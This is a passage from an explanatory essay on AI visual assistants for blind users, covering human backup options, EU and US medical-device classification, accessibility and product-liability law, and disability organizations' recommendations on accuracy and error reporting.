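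Even an audible warning at the start of a session doesn't help with a particular step or label ten minutes later. A review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial systems lack two features that could help, according to the news article *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), published on December 5. One is a safety-first hazard interrupt, an alert that takes priority over whatever else the device is doing. The other is a reliability cue for each output, such as a signal that one number on a label is doubtful. The review proposes a framework that adapts the division of work between person and device to the task.

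Both gaps fit the earlier evidence. But adding an interrupt would not by itself make walking safer while models still miss hazards as often as they did in VIABench. A wrong alert also does more harm when it interrupts everything else.

### Getting from the AI to a person

In Be My AI, a user who doubts an answer can open "Ask more" and call a sighted volunteer. Calls are free and available at any hour. Be My Eyes says the average wait is less than ten seconds and most calls last between one and five minutes. Calling a volunteer is therefore not necessarily slower than using AI, which often takes several minutes and more than one photograph. The company tells volunteers that they can answer "I'm not sure" and that honesty is better than a guess.

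However, Be My Eyes' rules sharply restrict human backup for questions about medicine. The company tells callers not to share information about their medication or health conditions, and its terms prohibit sharing health information with ordinary volunteers. The terms also ban using AI for critical matters, but urge anyone who does so anyway to have a human review the result before acting. Someone who follows that advice by showing a volunteer a medicine box breaks the rule against sharing health information.

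The terms let users share private information with trusted members of a group set up in the app, or with a company that offers support through it, but a ban on critical health uses still applies to the whole service. The safest reading is that someone unsure of a dose should phone the pharmacy.

Keeping health information from volunteers makes sense because they are strangers and Be My Eyes records the calls. Users give the company a permanent license to use the recordings in its business. A caller who shows a volunteer a prescription label may reveal more, and for longer, than they would by asking a neighbor.

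| Backup | Who helps | Cost to the user | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be My Eyes volunteer | A sighted member of the public | Free | Recorded calls; no health or financial information |
| Company in the Be My Eyes directory | A representative of that company | Free | Opening hours; only that company's products and services |
| Aira | A trained, paid agent | $65 a month, in an example from Chang and colleagues | Price |
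| Call a Companion on Envision's glasses | A trusted person whom the user calls | Requires the glasses | The person has to be free and willing |

Price affects who can have a person check the AI's answers. At $65 a month, Aira would cost $780 a year, while Be My Eyes is free. Aira's agents work under confidentiality agreements, which may be worth the price to someone who often handles private papers.

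Pratt Institute's *Assistive Technology* (2026) describes how the companion on an Envision call sees the wearer's camera feed and talks through the glasses' speakers, for example while the wearer tries on clothes. This option may not last, because Envision may stop development at the end of December. Wearers of Meta's glasses can call a Be My Eyes volunteer hands-free by voice. They first need the Meta AI app and a Meta account, according to Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses*. All these video calls need a working connection, so human help can fail in the same places as the AI, such as a basement or stairwell.

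Human backup also stops during road crossings. Guide Dogs NSW, an Australian charity, has its orientation and mobility specialists stop engaging with users while they cross, to avoid distracting them. If trained specialists stay silent then, there is little reason for an AI model or an untrained volunteer to keep talking.

Practice away from crossings has been looser. In an interview for Hadley's *Be My Eyes*, chief executive Mike Buckley recalled helping a man who was lost in an Indian town and was showing him the street signs. The app had 7.4 million volunteers at the time, so the call came before the current terms. The call shows how easily a request for information turns into guidance for a walk, although reading a sign aloud is different from replacing a cane, and the man may have been using one.

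### When an assistant counts as a medical device

Microsoft declares Seeing AI a class I medical device in the European Union, the lowest of four risk classes. The declaration already appeared in Microsoft's *Seeing AI User Manual* (2023). BSI's *Cracking the Code* (2025), a presentation on device classification, explains that under EU law, manufacturers are responsible for classifying their own products and, for ordinary class I devices, also declare themselves that the products meet the rules. Devices in higher classes need approval from a notified body, an independent organization that checks devices before companies sell them.

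Device status still has one practical benefit. Microsoft asks people in its manual to report any serious incident to the company and to their national authority, so an injury from a misread label could enter an official record, which rarely happens otherwise. But the system was designed mainly for physical devices. The manual doesn't mention that the app might make up a number, though it does state that the app needs no cleaning, disinfection or sterilization.

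The class also affects what the EU's AI Act requires. Under the Act's main rule for products, medical AI is high-risk only if a notified body has to assess it, according to the EU's expert group on medical devices (MDCG, 2025). An ordinary class I device does not need that assessment. The Act requires companies to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use of high-risk AI. Seeing AI's class places it outside that rule, so Microsoft can warn that the app is "not always accurate" without giving a figure.

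The medical disclaimers may help keep the app in the lowest class. The EU's 2017 device regulation puts software in a higher class if its maker intends it to provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A company that advertised an app for reading doses might meet that description, and would then need a notified body and face the high-risk rules. A company that tells users not to read doses with its app is less likely to meet it, even if many users do so anyway. This gives companies a reason to prohibit reading doses instead of measuring and improving the app's accuracy at it.

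*MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the guidance as a set of questions and answers to help manufacturers understand their responsibilities. The guidance does not settle the status of any particular assistant. Under the device regulation, a product's status depends on its intended purpose, which includes what the company says in its advertising. ChatGPT therefore doesn't become a medical device just because a blind person uses it to read a pill bottle.

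Under American law, too, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or mitigate a disease or other condition. The Food and Drug Administration has a low-risk category for electronic vision aids, and a camera sold only to blind people for reading print fits it more easily than a general chatbot does. No American or European authority appears to have ruled on whether Be My AI, ChatGPT's video mode or Meta's glasses are medical devices when blind people rely on them.

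### Accessible does not mean accurate

Accessibility law mostly concerns whether disabled people can use a product. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, requires makers of covered products to provide instructions and warnings through more than one sense. A safety message that appears only on a screen would seem to conflict with that requirement. But the Act covers only listed products and services, including smartphones, banking and online shopping, and it is unclear whether the list includes standalone visual assistants.

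In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to communicate effectively with disabled customers. Courts disagree about whether it covers companies that operate only online.

Neither law sets a minimum accuracy for an image description. An app could have correctly labeled buttons, work with every screen reader and still read out the wrong dose from a medicine box. A blind person could argue that the false description denies them equal access to the information on the box, but no court or regulator appears to have accepted that argument against a visual assistant. The complaint about ChatGPT's warning would be easier to make, because sighted users could see information that screen reader users could not reach.

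The AI Act has a similar gap. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Blind users of Be My AI already know they are using AI, but knowing that doesn't help them work out which answers are wrong.

### Whether a disclaimer protects the company

Suppose a user relies on Be My AI for a medication dose, takes too much and ends up in the hospital. Under its terms, Be My Eyes provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise accuracy. The user has waived all legal claims over the AI's output, and the terms cap the company's liability at $10,000. Disputes go to an arbitrator in San Francisco unless the user opted out in writing within 30 days, and the terms rule out class actions.

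How many of these limits a court would enforce depends on where the user lives. The terms state that some places don't allow all of them. They specify California law, under which courts generally refuse to enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence. Courts may enforce a waiver for ordinary negligence, and a user who ignored an explicit ban on using the product to read doses would have a difficult case. American courts have also not settled when software, let alone a sentence it produces, counts as a product under product liability law.

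European law restricts disclaimers more. Under EU rules on consumer contracts, terms that exclude liability for death or injury may be unfair. A new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it bars companies from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. That person could also bring a claim against the maker of a defective component, which might include the company that supplied the model.

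Three points in the directive bear on visual assistants:

- Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. Since many people are willing to use AI for medication labels, a company could hardly call that use unforeseeable.
- A warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, according to the directive's introductory text. But an injured person's own carelessness can reduce the compensation, so a clear ban on reading doses would still help the company.
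- The directive covers software but does not treat information as a product. The EU's highest court took a similar view of bad health advice in a newspaper in 2021.

The last point could decide the case. A company might argue that "100 mg" was merely wrong information, while the injured user would argue that software is defective if it makes up a number for an unreadable label. The user's argument seems stronger because the software was meant to read the label, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

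A claim also needs evidence. Be My AI now stores chats for 30 days and lets users keep selected ones longer, which it did not do in early 2024. Anyone harmed by a wrong answer should save the chat before it expires.

Under consumer protection law, American regulators do not let a company correct a misleading headline in the small print. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission required accessiBe, which sells an AI tool for making websites accessible, to pay $1 million over exaggerated claims about what the tool could do. The case did not involve image descriptions, and no regulator appears to have brought a similar one against a visual assistant. A company that advertises label reading but bans allergen checks only in its terms would run some risk under the small-print rule, though Be My Eyes can point out that its human volunteers read labels too.

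### What blind people's organizations ask for

Silverman and colleagues at the American Foundation for the Blind recommend that companies make AI more accurate and tell users clearly how accurate it is. They also ask for government guardrails on high-impact uses, mandatory data security, guaranteed accessibility, and more AI development aimed at disabled people's needs. The 19 disability organizations that helped with the survey did not write these recommendations.

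The foundation had reason to single out accuracy. In 2025 it gathered predictions from 32 experts on AI and disability, who expected that picture descriptions could contain mistakes users would not notice. In its survey, about 36% of disabled respondents put privacy protection ahead of AI's benefits, as did 43% of those without disabilities. For technical support requests involving private details such as an account number, 73% of all respondents preferred a person to a chatbot.

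Strict rules could also take useful tools away. Be My Eyes blocks descriptions of faces for users in Illinois because it fears a lawsuit under the state's biometric privacy law, even though it believes its descriptions are legal there. The Royal National Institute of Blind People and Guide Dogs have a similar worry about venues that ban smart glasses.

Requiring companies to prove accuracy before selling any assistant that might read a medicine dose could also lead large companies to switch the function off for everyone. A small company such as Envision, which is already looking for a partner, might be unable to pay for the assessment. Blind people would then go back to asking a neighbor or guessing which box was which, and regulators might never hear about the resulting mistakes.

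Some rules would carry much less of that risk. Requiring products to speak every safety warning aloud, or companies to publish error rates on photographs taken by blind people, would not remove any function. Published error rates would also give users the "clear expectations" that the foundation asks for. An accessible way to report wrong answers would cost more to run, but regulators could use the reports to find out whether misread doses are injuring people before deciding whether to restrict the function.
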